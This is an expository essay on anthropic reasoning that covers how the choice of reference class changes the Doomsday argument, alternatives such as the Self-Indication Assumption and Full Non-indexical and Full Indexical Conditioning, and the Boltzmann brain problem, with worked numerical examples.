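The factor of 1,000 assumes that all 200 trillion people are in your class. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, most of those people will live in the far future, and they may have very different bodies, beliefs and ways of thinking. If you leave out everyone after the first 200 billion because they are too unlike us, your class has 200 billion members whether humanity ends early or late. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability of an early end stays at 5%. If some of these descendants are similar enough to include, the result falls in between.

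| Members of your class if humanity lasts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an early end |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion | 1,000 to 1 | 98% |
| 20 trillion | 100 to 1 | 84% |
| 2 trillion | 10 to 1 | 34% |
| 200 billion | 1 to 1 | 5% |

All four rows use the same prior, the same evidence and the same forecast of how many people will live. They differ only in who counts as relevantly like you.

Bostrom defends the freedom to narrow the class with another example. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the man with the black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard in a mirror. We can treat each hour as one observer-moment. If the class includes all the moments, a black beard is seen in one moment out of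 four on heads and one out of two on tails. A man who sees that his beard is black should then assign heads a probability of 1/3, which shifts belief towards there being fewer people, as in the Doomsday argument. If his class includes only moments of seeing a black beard, every member has the same evidence however the coin landed, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

This solution has a drawback. While still in the dark, the man will agree that if his beard is black, the probability of tails is 2/3, because everyone in the dark has a black beard on tails but only half do on heads. Then the lights come on, he sees a black beard, and he says 1/2. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it, since he can no longer truthfully think "I am in the dark now". Bostrom admits that this shows only that the man may change his class, not that he must. Even so, it is strange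 that the man can predict, while in the dark, that he will abandon his conditional judgement as soon as he learns that its condition is true.

Bostrom puts some limits on the choice of reference class. The class can't contain only people with exactly your evidence, because that would make cosmology impossible. It shouldn't depend on arbitrary differences between people. And anyone who rejects the Doomsday argument and its relatives can't use a class that contains every observer. Within these limits, he suspects the choice will always be partly subjective, so reasonable people with the same evidence could use different classes. He compares this to the choice of priors, where many Bayesians already accept reasonable disagreement.

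Bostrom therefore proposes that we judge an anthropic argument by how many reference classes it works with. The inference about the 2.7-degree radiation needs only a class slightly wider than the people who share your exact evidence, so nearly everyone should accept it. Brandon Carter's attempt to estimate how many improbable steps human evolution required depends a little more on the choice of class. It would fail, for example, if your class contained only people who believe that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. The Doomsday argument needs a class that includes our remote descendants, and he thinks we need not accept one. He allows that the argument is stronger against the hypothesis that there will be vast numbers of future people very much like us.

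This seems a sensible test, but it can't refute the Doomsday argument by itself. Bostrom avoids a very wide class partly because it leads to conclusions like doomsday. Someone who finds those conclusions acceptable, as Leslie does, doesn't have that reason to narrow the class.

### Changing the weights

People can agree on who belongs to a class and still disagree about how much each member should count. Cosmologists face this problem in explaining the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that speeds up the universe's expansion. Its value is about 10^−123 in the natural units of physics, far smaller than theorists would expect. Steven Weinberg argued that if there are many universes with different values, only those with small values will form galaxies and therefore contain observers. Cosmologists later weighted each value by the amount of matter that collects into galaxies, as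 a stand-in for the number of observers, and got values comparable to the one we measure. Many physicists took this as a success for anthropic reasoning.

Roberto Trotta and Glenn Starkman object that the success depends on the weighting. In *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, they instead weight each universe by the largest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make, which is roughly the energy an observer can collect divided by the energy each observation needs. A smaller cosmological constant increases this number because space expands more slowly, so more matter stays within reach, and because the universe eventually becomes colder, so each observation needs less energy.

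Under this weighting, values far below ours dominate because each tenfold range of smaller values gets about the same weight as the next, and there are very many such ranges. The total weight would be infinite without a lower limit, so Trotta and Starkman take one from string theory, about 10^−377 times our value. They then calculate the probability of observing a constant at least as large as ours. That probability depends on how long observers take to become intelligent enough to start collecting energy.

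| When observers start collecting energy | Probability of a constant at least as large as ours |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the universe's present age | 5 in 10,000 |
| Its present age | 9 in a million |
| Ten times its present age | 4 in a trillion |

These figures depend on observers being too rare to compete for energy. They are also upper limits, because the calculation leaves out universes with a zero or negative constant. The theory of many universes fails badly if judged by these figures, but does well if judged by counting galaxies.

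Trotta and Starkman claim that neither physics nor probability theory gives any reason to prefer the usual weighting, and that without such a reason anthropic reasoning can't explain the constant. They don't claim that their own weighting is correct. You could call it artificial, since it counts looking up an old measurement as a new observation, without undermining their argument. Barlow's finding that the halfer's and thirder's estimates can converge doesn't answer that argument either, because both methods count observers.

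Forecasts of doomsday have the same weakness. The astrophysicist Richard Gott treats the present as a random moment in humanity's history. If our species is 200,000 years old, there is an even chance that it will last at least another 200,000 years. If you treat your birth as a random one among all human births, there is an even chance of at least 60 billion more, which would take about 460 years at roughly 130 million births a year. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, counts years of human life instead and gets about 200 more years at a population of 7 billion. All three methods assume that you are typical, but the first counts time, the second counts births, and the third counts years of life lived.

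### Does anything make the assumption true?

Leslie anticipated the complaint that no deity drew our souls from an urn and put them into bodies. He replied that we use urns to think about many things that involve no urn. For example, if Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike none, although they drive equally often, we can ask how likely someone drawing balls marked "Jim" and "Mike" would be to draw "Jim" twenty times in a row. Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, answers that an urn is a good model when there is a chance process for it to represent. Jim and Mike each have some tendency to crash, but nothing has a tendency to assign people to places in human history.

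Sober also thinks that the sampling assumption is false, and he looks for consequences that we can test. If your place in a group's history is random, it will on average be in the middle. You should therefore expect to turn up earlier in groups that end early than in equally old groups that end late. We can test this with organisations because a person can belong to several of them, but to only one species. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. If both were equally old, the sampling assumption would lead us to expect the Numismatic Association to disband first. He sees no sign of this pattern in organisations, cities or magazines. We would expect it only if joining a group somehow started a process that later destroyed it.

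This test is weaker than it appears. Sober relies on what we would all expect, not on data. We also know why children join coin clubs and professors join philosophical associations, and Leslie recommends thinking of yourself as typical only when you lack evidence to the contrary. So the example shows that treating yourself as a random sample is a bad rule when you know how you came to be in a group, but not that it is a bad rule when you don't know.

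Sober's criticism of Gott rests on firmer evidence. In 1969 Gott predicted how long the Soviet Union would last, and its collapse came within his range. But for a regime about 50 years old, that range ran from 1.3 to 1,950 more years, and the same assumption implausibly implies that one such regime in forty will last even longer. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a group of related species faces the same risk of extinction however long it has existed, whereas Gott's method implies that older groups tend to have more time left.

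The assumption did well for Broadway shows. Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals running on Broadway in 1993, and 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002. When he made the list, 20 of these were in the first half of their runs and 18 were in the second, about what random sampling would produce. This supports Sober's main point that whether your position resembles a random draw depends on the case, and we have to find out by looking. For humanity as a whole, we have no list of comparable cases to check.

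The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that probabilities belong here at all. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) observes that a deck of cards doesn't by itself give the ace of hearts a probability of 1/52. Someone has to shuffle the deck and deal a card, and a universe full of observers is like a deck that nobody has shuffled. Bostrom would reply that his probabilities describe what it is reasonable to believe, not a physical process, and that they come from a limited principle of indifference. Norton answers that if our evidence favours no observer over any other, we can conclude only that it supports each possibility equally. It doesn't follow that the degrees of support must add up to 1, as probabilities do. The problem gets worse when we are equally indifferent among people, among minutes of experience and among civilisations, since each would give us a different set of probabilities.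 Norton's alternative is a logic of neutral support, one of several ways to represent ignorance.

He also rejects Bostrom's claim that science in a large universe depends on SSA. To test the theory that the radiation is at 3.1 degrees, we only need to know how likely our own instrument would be to read 2.7 if the theory were true. That reading would be very unlikely, whatever other observers see elsewhere. This answer works well when a theory predicts the same result for every working instrument, but it is less helpful when the quantity varies from place to place. A theory of many universes doesn't predict what our instruments should read until we weight the universes by how likely each is to be ours, and Trotta and Starkman dispute that weighting.

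### The case against self-location

Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, gives a more general version of these objections in *Against Self-Location*. She argues that when all the people you might be live in the same world, reason never requires you to give them any particular probabilities. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your probabilities can reflect the biological process that determined when you woke. But if someone makes a perfect duplicate of you and you wonder which of the two you are, there are physical facts about each of them but no process that put you into one body or the other, so your probabilities have nothing to reflect.

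Supporters of sampling often appeal to bets, as in the story of the emeralds. Adlam replies with an example adapted from David Albert. Experimenters make five copies of a sleeping woman and destroy the original. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to her number. The copies then wake, and each must bet on her own number before she can tell how heavy she is. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five have that number. If they care about one another in proportion to body weight, they should all bet on 10. Once they have decided whose winnings matter, they can work out the best bet without discovering any further fact. Adlam concludes that the supposed probabilities only describe how much we care about each copy.

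Armstrong made a similar and good objection to betting arguments about Sleeping Beauty. It shows that these bets can't separate what the copies believe from what they value, but not that the copies believe nothing in particular or that every belief would be equally reasonable. Adlam extends the argument to truth, since we can't say which probabilities lead to true beliefs until we say whose beliefs count. That leaves only principles such as Center Indifference, which gives equal probability to centers in the same world that you can't tell apart using your evidence. Adlam compares this to a rule that every side of a die is equally likely. Such a rule settles the probabilities, but it would be wrong for a loaded die. We can discover that a die is loaded by examining how it falls, but we could never make a similar discovery about which person you are.

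The blogger dadadarren (2020), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating "I" as a starting point for reasoning, not as the result of a draw. On this view, you can reason from your own point of view or from an imaginary view of the whole universe, but you must not combine them. From your own point of view, you are this person, and that needs no explanation. From the outside view, you can ask how likely a randomly chosen observer is to have some property, but no observer is marked as "me". SSA combines the two, because it needs the outside view to make the draw and your own point of view to say who was drawn.

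Later comments under the post *the first person perspective is not a random sample* apply this to a machine that fills 100 numbered rooms. If the machine creates 100 people and then assigns them to rooms at random, you have a 1% chance of being in room 53. If it instead creates one person in each room, dadadarren says that your chance of being in room 53 has no numerical value. Neither dadadarren nor Adlam objects to Bostrom's explanation that drivers often find themselves in the slow lane because it contains more cars. A driver exists before choosing a lane, and events on the road determine which lane the driver ends up in.

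### How far symmetry can take us

The best reply to these critics is that equal probabilities don't require a lottery. Nobody drew the trillionth digit of pi at random, and it could not have been different. Yet someone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, because nothing they know favours one over another. Norton could answer that the ten digits occur about equally often in pi, which supports these probabilities. But there is also a fact about what fraction of the people with emeralds live in the later century. It is hard to see why we can apply a frequency among digits to one digit but not a frequency among people to one person.

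Adam Elga argues for equal probabilities rather than simply assuming them. Al goes to sleep, and experimenters make a perfect duplicate of him, Dup. They toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then wake both. In a second version, they wake only one of them and tell him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is Dup. He should surely give heads 10%. Elga infers that in the original version, each should give heads 10% if he supposes that one of those two combinations is true. Let *a* be the probability each should give to being Al, and assume that the coin's result is independent of who he is. Then 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) must equal 0.1, and the only solution is *a* = 1/2.

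Adlam rejects the inference from the second version to the first. Before the man learns that only two combinations are possible, he is also wondering who he is within a single world. Afterwards, the two combinations lie in different worlds, so ordinary chances apply. She concludes that the probability he gives to heads when he supposes that only these two are possible need not match the one he should adopt when he learns it. This is consistent, but it gives up a very useful connection between supposing and learning for no better reason than to avoid the answer 1/2.

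A commenter on dadadarren's post raises another difficulty for the critics. Suppose you and your duplicate are called L and R, and you don't know which you are. You can win $1,000 by correctly saying "I am L", or $999 by correctly saying "I am not L". The experimenter gives each of you a machine with a button for each answer, which pays out if you press the right one. According to dadadarren, there is no rational choice if you want only to maximise your own winnings. The experimenter then says that a coin toss will decide whether to swap the machines, tosses the coin, and leaves them where they are. Now dadadarren agrees that each button has a 1/2 chance of paying, so you should press the one that pays more. It is hard to believe that a coin toss that moved nothing could make a meaningless question easy to answer, and more natural to conclude that the chances were already equal.

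So equal probabilities seem reasonable for exact duplicates in a world whose contents you know, even though nobody was picked at random. The emerald case is close enough to this, provided that nothing in your surroundings reveals the century. But symmetry doesn't determine whether to count people or moments when observers live for different lengths of time or think at different speeds, and the two ways of counting then give different probabilities.

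It also fails to support the Doomsday argument. You know roughly when you were born, so your evidence easily distinguishes you from someone born 10,000 years from now. To get the likelihoods of 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion, you have to imagine not knowing your birth rank and then learning it. The result depends on what else you imagine forgetting, and your actual evidence doesn't settle that. If you forget everything except that you are human, you might be any of the 200 trillion. If you remember what it is like to have a mind such as yours, you can rule out descendants who think in very different ways, and the shift towards an early end disappears.

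## Can the choice of group be made not to matter?

The Doomsday argument makes an early end to humanity 98% probable if your reference class includes our remote descendants, but only 5% probable if it doesn't. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, calls the argument absurd mainly because its conclusion depends on this choice. Bostrom had compared choosing a class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a choice of class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us. Such a judgement shouldn't affect how long we expect humanity to last.

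### Adding the Self-Indication Assumption

Neal shows that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result if you combine SSA with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). You first apply SIA by multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers your class would contain if it were true, and then apply SSA.

Suppose there are 10 observers on theory A and 1,000 on theory B, and you find the two theories equally plausible. One observer has exactly your data on A, and five do on B. If your class contains everyone, SSA gives your data a probability of 1/10 on A and 5/1,000 on B, which favours A by 20 to 1. If your class contains only astronomers, of whom there are 4 on A and 20 on B, the probabilities are 1/4 and 5/20, and SSA favours neither theory. If you also apply SIA, which weights each theory by the number of observers in your class, both classes favour B by 5 to 1.

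| Class | SSA alone, odds of A to B | Prior odds after SIA | SSA and SIA together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (10 or 1,000) | 20 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 |
| Astronomers (4 or 20) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

SIA multiplies by the size of the class and SSA divides by it, so the class size cancels, leaving only the number of observers who have your data. The class must include all of those observers but can otherwise be as wide or narrow as you like. The LessWrong post *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don’t matter* gives a proof for any finite number of possible universes.

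Under SIA, you don't have to decide who is similar to you, but you still have to count the observers with your data. This can be difficult, because you have to decide what it takes to have your experience. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, imagine that two computers run identical simulations of you, which are about to have different experiences. Another 99 computers copy each state of the first one's memory into their own, without calculating anything. If those copies count as observers, the odds are 100 to 1 that you will have the first computer's experience, and if they don't, the odds are even. Schneider and Olum find no clear reason to exclude the copies, or even a magnetic tape that merely stores the states.

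### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA also has a consequence that many people find unacceptable, known as the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom imagines two cosmological theories that fit the ordinary evidence equally well. In Neal's version, the first predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the second predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will consider the first theory a trillion times more probable before anyone has run an experiment to decide between them. If physicists then run an experiment with only a one in a billion chance of giving the wrong result, and it favours the second theory, the philosopher will still give odds of 1,000 to 1 for the first.

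Neal thinks SIA gives the right answer when the universe is the same size under each theory and the theories differ only in how densely observers populate it. Under a theory Marochnik published in 1983, earth-like planets could exist only in a narrow region of the galaxy, which appeared to include our sun. Suppose the region contains a tenth of the galaxy's stars, and under the rival theory such planets can exist everywhere. Someone who uses SSA without SIA, with all intelligent observers in the reference class, will find that the sun's position favours Marochnik's theory by 10 to 1, because under the rival theory an observer would probably live elsewhere. Someone who adds SIA starts with odds of 10 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it implies fewer observers, and the sun's position brings the odds back to even.

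To judge between these answers, Neal imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live inside every star. The ones in our sun exist under both theories. They discover that their star has an inhabited planet and lies in the special region, where both theories allow such planets, so they have no reason to prefer either theory. In the same way, finding a fish in an acidic lake doesn't suggest that this kind of fish lives only in acidic lakes. To find out, you would have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. The star-beings have the same evidence as we do, so it would be odd if we disagreed with them.

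A supporter of SSA without SIA can restore agreement between humans and star-beings by putting them in one class. Both then favour Marochnik by 10 to 1 if each star contains a dozen star-beings, but neither theory if each star contains trillions. The number of creatures inside stars seems irrelevant to a theory about where planets form.

Neal acknowledges that this defence doesn't help when the theories disagree about the size of the universe itself, and in those cases he questions the priors. We have some basis for judging where eels are likely to spawn, because we know about other fish and about ocean currents, but neither experience nor evolution has prepared us to judge how large a universe is likely to be. He therefore sees no clear reason to reject SIA over its strange results in such cases. But if nobody can justify the priors, the trillion-to-one odds that depend on them are also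 unjustified, so the philosopher should still be less confident.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal regards SSA and SIA together as a roundabout way of reaching the right answers. He prefers Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), in which you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, leaving out that it is you. Let ε be the very small probability that any given observer has all your memories. If there are *N* such observers, the probability that at least one of them has your memories is

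1 − (1 − ε)^*N* ≈ *N*ε

as long as *N*ε is much less than 1. If one theory has 10 observers and another has 1,000, the probabilities are 10ε and 1,000ε, so FNC favours the second by 100 to 1. SIA gives the same result when each observer is equally likely to have your data. FNC doesn't need a reference class, because creatures that could not have had your memories add nothing to the probability that someone has them.

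It is important to use all your memories, including the ones that seem irrelevant. Suppose you take part in an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Everyone tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. The probability that such a person took part is proportional to the number of subjects, so the probability of 20 subjects is 9.5%. You would get the same figure by treating yourself as someone the experimenters might not have recruited.

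FNC leads Neal to answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. No two awakenings are exactly alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, so Beauty's precise experience has two chances to occur on tails and only one on heads. Neal supports this answer with a story that doesn't involve amnesia. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. On tails he will have a child with each woman, and on heads he will have a child only in the port listed first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know which port is listed first. Your mother was certain to have a child with him on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you then learn that your port is listed first, the probability returns to 1/2. Your mother would reason the same way, and she would not be tempted to wonder whether she might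 have been the other child.

FNC also removes the Doomsday argument's shift towards an early end, because someone with your birth rank and memories is equally likely to exist however many people come later. But it leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion for the same reason as SIA, and it has a further problem in a very large universe. Neal estimates that human brains could hold about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, while the observable universe has room for perhaps 10^42 observers over its history. An exact duplicate of you is therefore very unlikely unless the universe is enormously larger than the part we can see. If it is that large, someone with your memories almost certainly exists on every theory, so you can't use your observations to tell the theories apart. The same difficulty led Bostrom to SSA.

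Tomasik points out in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that FNC itself favours universes of this size, since they make your existence most probable. Neal advises ignoring the problem for now, as everyone does in everyday life, and expecting that the infinities in current cosmology will either disappear or make little difference. That is reasonable for local questions, but Neal accepts that most current cosmological theories imply an infinite universe, so FNC cannot be used to assess many of the theories that anthropic arguments are supposed to test.

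*Anthropics*, another LessWrong post, explains that FNC can also make your probabilities change in a way you could have predicted. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 1,000 identical copies, with equal probability. Someone with your memories exists either way, so FNC gives each possibility 1/2. Each copy then tosses a coin 30 times. Whatever sequence you get, at least one copy is about 1,000 times as likely to get it if there are 1,000 copies, so the probability of 1,000 copies jumps to 99.9%. You knew before the tosses that this would happen, yet under FNC your probability had to stay at 50% until you saw the results. If you later forget every toss but the last, the probability falls to about 67%.

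This kind of trouble is hard to avoid once people can be duplicated. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* describes a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she wakes in Room 1 on heads, but on tails is duplicated, with one copy waking in Room 1 and the other in Room 2. On Sunday she should give heads 1/2. On Tuesday she sees her room number. If it is 2, heads is impossible, and if it is 1, she should give heads 1/2, since exactly one person would have seen that number either way. Let *p* be her probability on Sunday of later seeing Room 1. By the ordinary rules, her probability for heads on Sunday must be the weighted average of its possible values on Tuesday, so 1/2 = *p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which makes *p* equal to 1. But she can't be certain of seeing Room 1 when there may be a copy of her in Room 2. SIA keeps the Sunday and Tuesday values and gives up the averaging rule.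 SSA usually keeps the rule, but then someone who sees Room 1 must give heads 2/3. The conflict between principles that Barlow found therefore remains even without a reference class.

### Letting your information choose the class

The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle proposed keeping reference classes and testing them against observations, as we test theories. Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, objects that no reference class is the true one, so there is nothing for us to discover by testing them.

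Friederich, a philosopher, proposes instead that your class should contain exactly the observers you could be, given your background information. He applies this rule to an example from Hartle and Srednicki, in which one theory says that intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere greatly outnumber humans and another says that there are only humans. Neal discusses a similar case, in which there will be at most a trillion humans and, if Jupiter is inhabited, 10,000 times as many beings there. If your class includes both species, being human has a probability of about 1/10,000 on the first theory and 1 on the second. SSA then makes you almost certain that Jupiter is uninhabited, although nobody has looked. Under Friederich's rule, the creatures on Jupiter don't belong in your class, because you know that you are a human living on Earth and so could not be one of them. Being human therefore doesn't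 change the odds that your ordinary evidence gives the two theories.

You could try to revive the argument by setting aside your knowledge that you are human, so that for all you know you live on Jupiter. Friederich objects, with good reason, that it is unclear what else you would have to set aside, such as the results from particle accelerators that humans built. It is also unclear how probable you would find life on Jupiter if you knew so little, so you could not trust the resulting calculation.

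The same reply causes difficulties for arguments that Friederich wants to keep. A cosmologist who wants to know whether a theory of many universes explains the value of the cosmological constant has to set aside the fact that astronomers have measured it. Otherwise everyone in the class observes our value, and the theory gets no credit for predicting it. Friederich doubts there is a single best way to choose which information to set aside. He asks only that, for every theory under test, we can work out who we could be and give reasons for our priors. His rule produces a definite class once you fix your background information, but two people who set aside different facts will still get different classes.

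### Existing and being selected

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the reference class but argue that it doesn't affect any important conclusion, provided it is large enough. They take up a method that Neal had mentioned and set aside, called Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC). You update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists and that a random selection from the observers picked out that person. For a reasoner called Alice,

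P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The first factor comes from FNC and the second from SSA. Their product is ε both with 10 observers (10ε × 1/10) and with 1,000 (1,000ε × 1/1,000), so FIC doesn't favor the theory with more observers. Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories and can't predict which observer will use it. They don't believe that a selection literally took place.

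In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and grew up in a prison cell. She has read about Wales and the United States but has no idea how many people live in either. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance ε of being exactly Alice, so the probability that she exists is ε times the population of Wales. The probability of her selection is 1 divided by the combined population. The product is proportional to Wales's share of that population:

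*N*(Wales) / (*N*(Wales) + *N*(USA))

Suppose Alice began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so Wales had a 1/2 chance of being the larger country. Multiplying the probability of each share by the share itself gives more weight to higher shares, and the probability that Wales is larger rises to 3/4.

Wales is much smaller than the United States, and someone from Monaco who reasoned in this way would also conclude that Monaco is probably the larger country. Brewer and colleagues answer that any statistical method goes wrong when the data happen to be unrepresentative. This seems fair, because if everyone in the two countries used Alice's method, most of them, the Americans, would be right.

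Brewer and colleagues use the chain rule for proportions to show when the choice of class doesn't matter. The total population would be different if Alice had been selected from the United Kingdom and North America combined. But Wales's share of that larger class is its share of the United Kingdom multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the class. If Alice wants to know Wales's share of the United Kingdom, and thinks it is independent of the United Kingdom's share of the class, she can ignore the latter. For example, suppose Wales is equally likely to hold 10% or 20% of the United Kingdom's people. Alice is twice as likely to be Welsh if the figure is 20%, so learning that she is Welsh raises the probability of 20% to 2/3, whether her class is the United Kingdom or the world.

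They also require the class to cover everything the question is about. To learn about Wales's share of the United Kingdom, Alice needs a class that includes the whole United Kingdom. If she includes only herself, the second factor is always 1, and FIC becomes FNC.

Their main application is to the question of how common life is. Let θ be the probability that life arises on a suitable planet, and φ the probability that life there leads to conscious observers. Alice gives each a log-uniform prior, which treats every tenfold range as equally likely. If the lowest value she considers is 10^−30, for example, θ begins with only a 10% chance of being above 0.001. Under FNC, the probability that Alice exists is proportional to θφ, and updating on her existence makes every value of θ between the lower limit and 1 equally likely. Alice then concludes, from her existence alone, that there is a 99.9%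 chance that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

FIC avoids this conclusion. If there are *N* suitable planets, the probability that Alice exists and is selected is

ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^*N*)

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one planet produces observers. It is close to 1 whenever θφ is well above 1/*N*, so with a million planets, Alice's existence is evidence only against values of θφ below about one in a million. This agrees with the widely held view that our existence is little evidence of how common life is, as long as the universe was likely to produce observers somewhere.

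Brewer and colleagues also discuss why we live near a sun-like star when smaller, cooler stars are more common. They count individuals, not planets or civilisations, because each individual has a separate set of memories. Our location might therefore mean only that civilisations near sun-like stars have larger populations, not that those civilisations are more numerous.

### A thousand outsiders

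A small example shows how far the choice of class can be ignored. Suppose Wales and the United States each contain either one person or three, independently and with equal probability. Alice is Welsh and wants to know how many people live in Wales. If her class is everyone in the two countries, she multiplies the prior probability of each combination of populations by the fraction of those people who live in Wales. Now suppose her class also includes 1,000 people from elsewhere. Their number is known, so including them adds no uncertainty, and both classes contain everyone her question is about.

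| People in Wales and the USA | Prior | Class is the two countries | Class adds 1,000 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.374 |
| *Wales has 3* | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| *Wales is larger* | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Adding 1,000 outsiders to the class hardly changes the probability that Wales is larger, but it raises the probability that Wales has three people from 0.625 to about 0.75. By the chain rule, Wales's share of the class is its share of the two countries multiplied by the two countries' share of the class. Without outsiders, the second factor is always 1. With 1,000 of them, it is 2/1,002 if each country has one person and 6/1,006 if each has three, so it is about three times as large in the second case. Alice now also treats the fact that she comes from one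 of these two countries as evidence, and this was more likely if they have more people.

Even the conclusion about which country is larger is unaffected by the class only because of the priors. In this example, the average total is four people whatever Wales's share is, so Alice learns nothing about the share by learning about the total. Suppose instead she knows that the United States has exactly two people. Wales is then larger only if it has three, and a larger share always goes with a larger total. The probability that Wales is larger is 0.64 if the class is the two countries and 0.75 if it includes the outsiders. Brewer and colleagues give a formula that allows for such dependence, and remark that dependent priors are normal in applications of FIC. Their claim that the class doesn't affect substantive conclusions therefore holds only in special cases.

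FNC also gives 0.75. When the class contains enough outsiders, its total size is almost the same on every hypothesis, so dividing by it has almost no effect. Bostrom's answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem approach 1/3 for the same reason when Beauty's class includes many people outside the experiment. FIC therefore turns into FNC both when the class is just Alice, as Brewer and colleagues say, and when the class is very large and consists mostly of things whose number she already knows.

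This affects their conclusion about life. They leave the class of conscious observers vague and expect that changing it would make little difference. They also say that a reference class need not involve consciousness, and that one could reason the same way about a rock. Suppose there are either 10 or 1,000 observers, and Alice's class also contains a million rocks. The probability that she exists and is selected is 10ε / 1,000,010 with 10 observers and 1,000ε / 1,001,000 with 1,000. FIC now favours the larger number by about 100 to 1, just as the presumptuous philosopher would. Brewer and colleagues could reply that Alice isn't representative of rocks. That is surely right, but then we have to decide what she is representative of before we can use the method to estimate the number of observers.

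## If most minds with your experience were Boltzmann brains, would you probably be one?

You can leave rocks out of your reference class because they have no experiences, and beings on Jupiter because their experiences differ from yours. Some Boltzmann brains are harder to leave out because, if enough form by chance, some will have exactly your present sensations and apparent memories. Even a class that contains only observers with your exact evidence includes these brains, so narrowing the class, which is how Bostrom escaped the Doomsday argument, does not exclude them.

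### Why a universe might fill with random brains

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same on a large scale. A gas moves towards high entropy because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. But its particles keep moving, and now and then they fall into an ordered arrangement by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation is proportional to e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in entropy, so large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones.

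In 1896 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be infinitely old and disordered as a whole, and that our part of it might be a large fluctuation. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes a flaw that Arthur Eddington found in this idea in 1931. If we see order only because observers need some, we should expect to see only as much as they need, not a sky full of galaxies. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended this reasoning to conclude that the smallest fluctuation containing an observer would be something like a lone brain surrounded by disorder.

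Such a brain's memories would not be evidence about the past. A photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence that there was a party, but if the photograph formed by chance, it gives no reason to think the party happened.

Few cosmologists worried about this until 1998, when astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant. If it never changes, space will empty out, but quantum effects will keep its temperature slightly above absolute zero. If that state lasts forever and still fluctuates, brains will keep forming. Carroll estimates that making one requires a drop in entropy of about 10^66, so the chance of one forming in any particular place and period is about e^(−10^66). In a universe that ended today, there would have been practically no Boltzmann brains. In one that lasted e^(10^122) seconds, there would be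 about e^(10^122) of them, compared with at most 10^124 ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains would be the vast majority almost regardless of how large a brain has to be.

The prediction is not certain. Carroll and two colleagues argue that empty space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing happens, so no brains would form, but their argument depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics. Space might also decay into a different state before any brains formed. Even at a rate fast enough to prevent them, the decay would have only about a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching Earth within a century. The philosophical question is what you should believe if the evidence came to favour a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

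### From the universe to yourself

*Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2024) divides the sceptical argument into two steps. You first infer, by ordinary scientific standards, that nearly all minds with your present experience are Boltzmann brains. You then apply a principle of indifference and conclude that you are almost certainly one of them.

The principle of Center Indifference gives equal probability to centers in the same world that you can't tell apart using your evidence. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard imagines that 1,000 beings at various times have exactly your experience and that 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. If you are sure of this, Center Indifference requires you to give a probability of 999/1,000 to being a Boltzmann brain.

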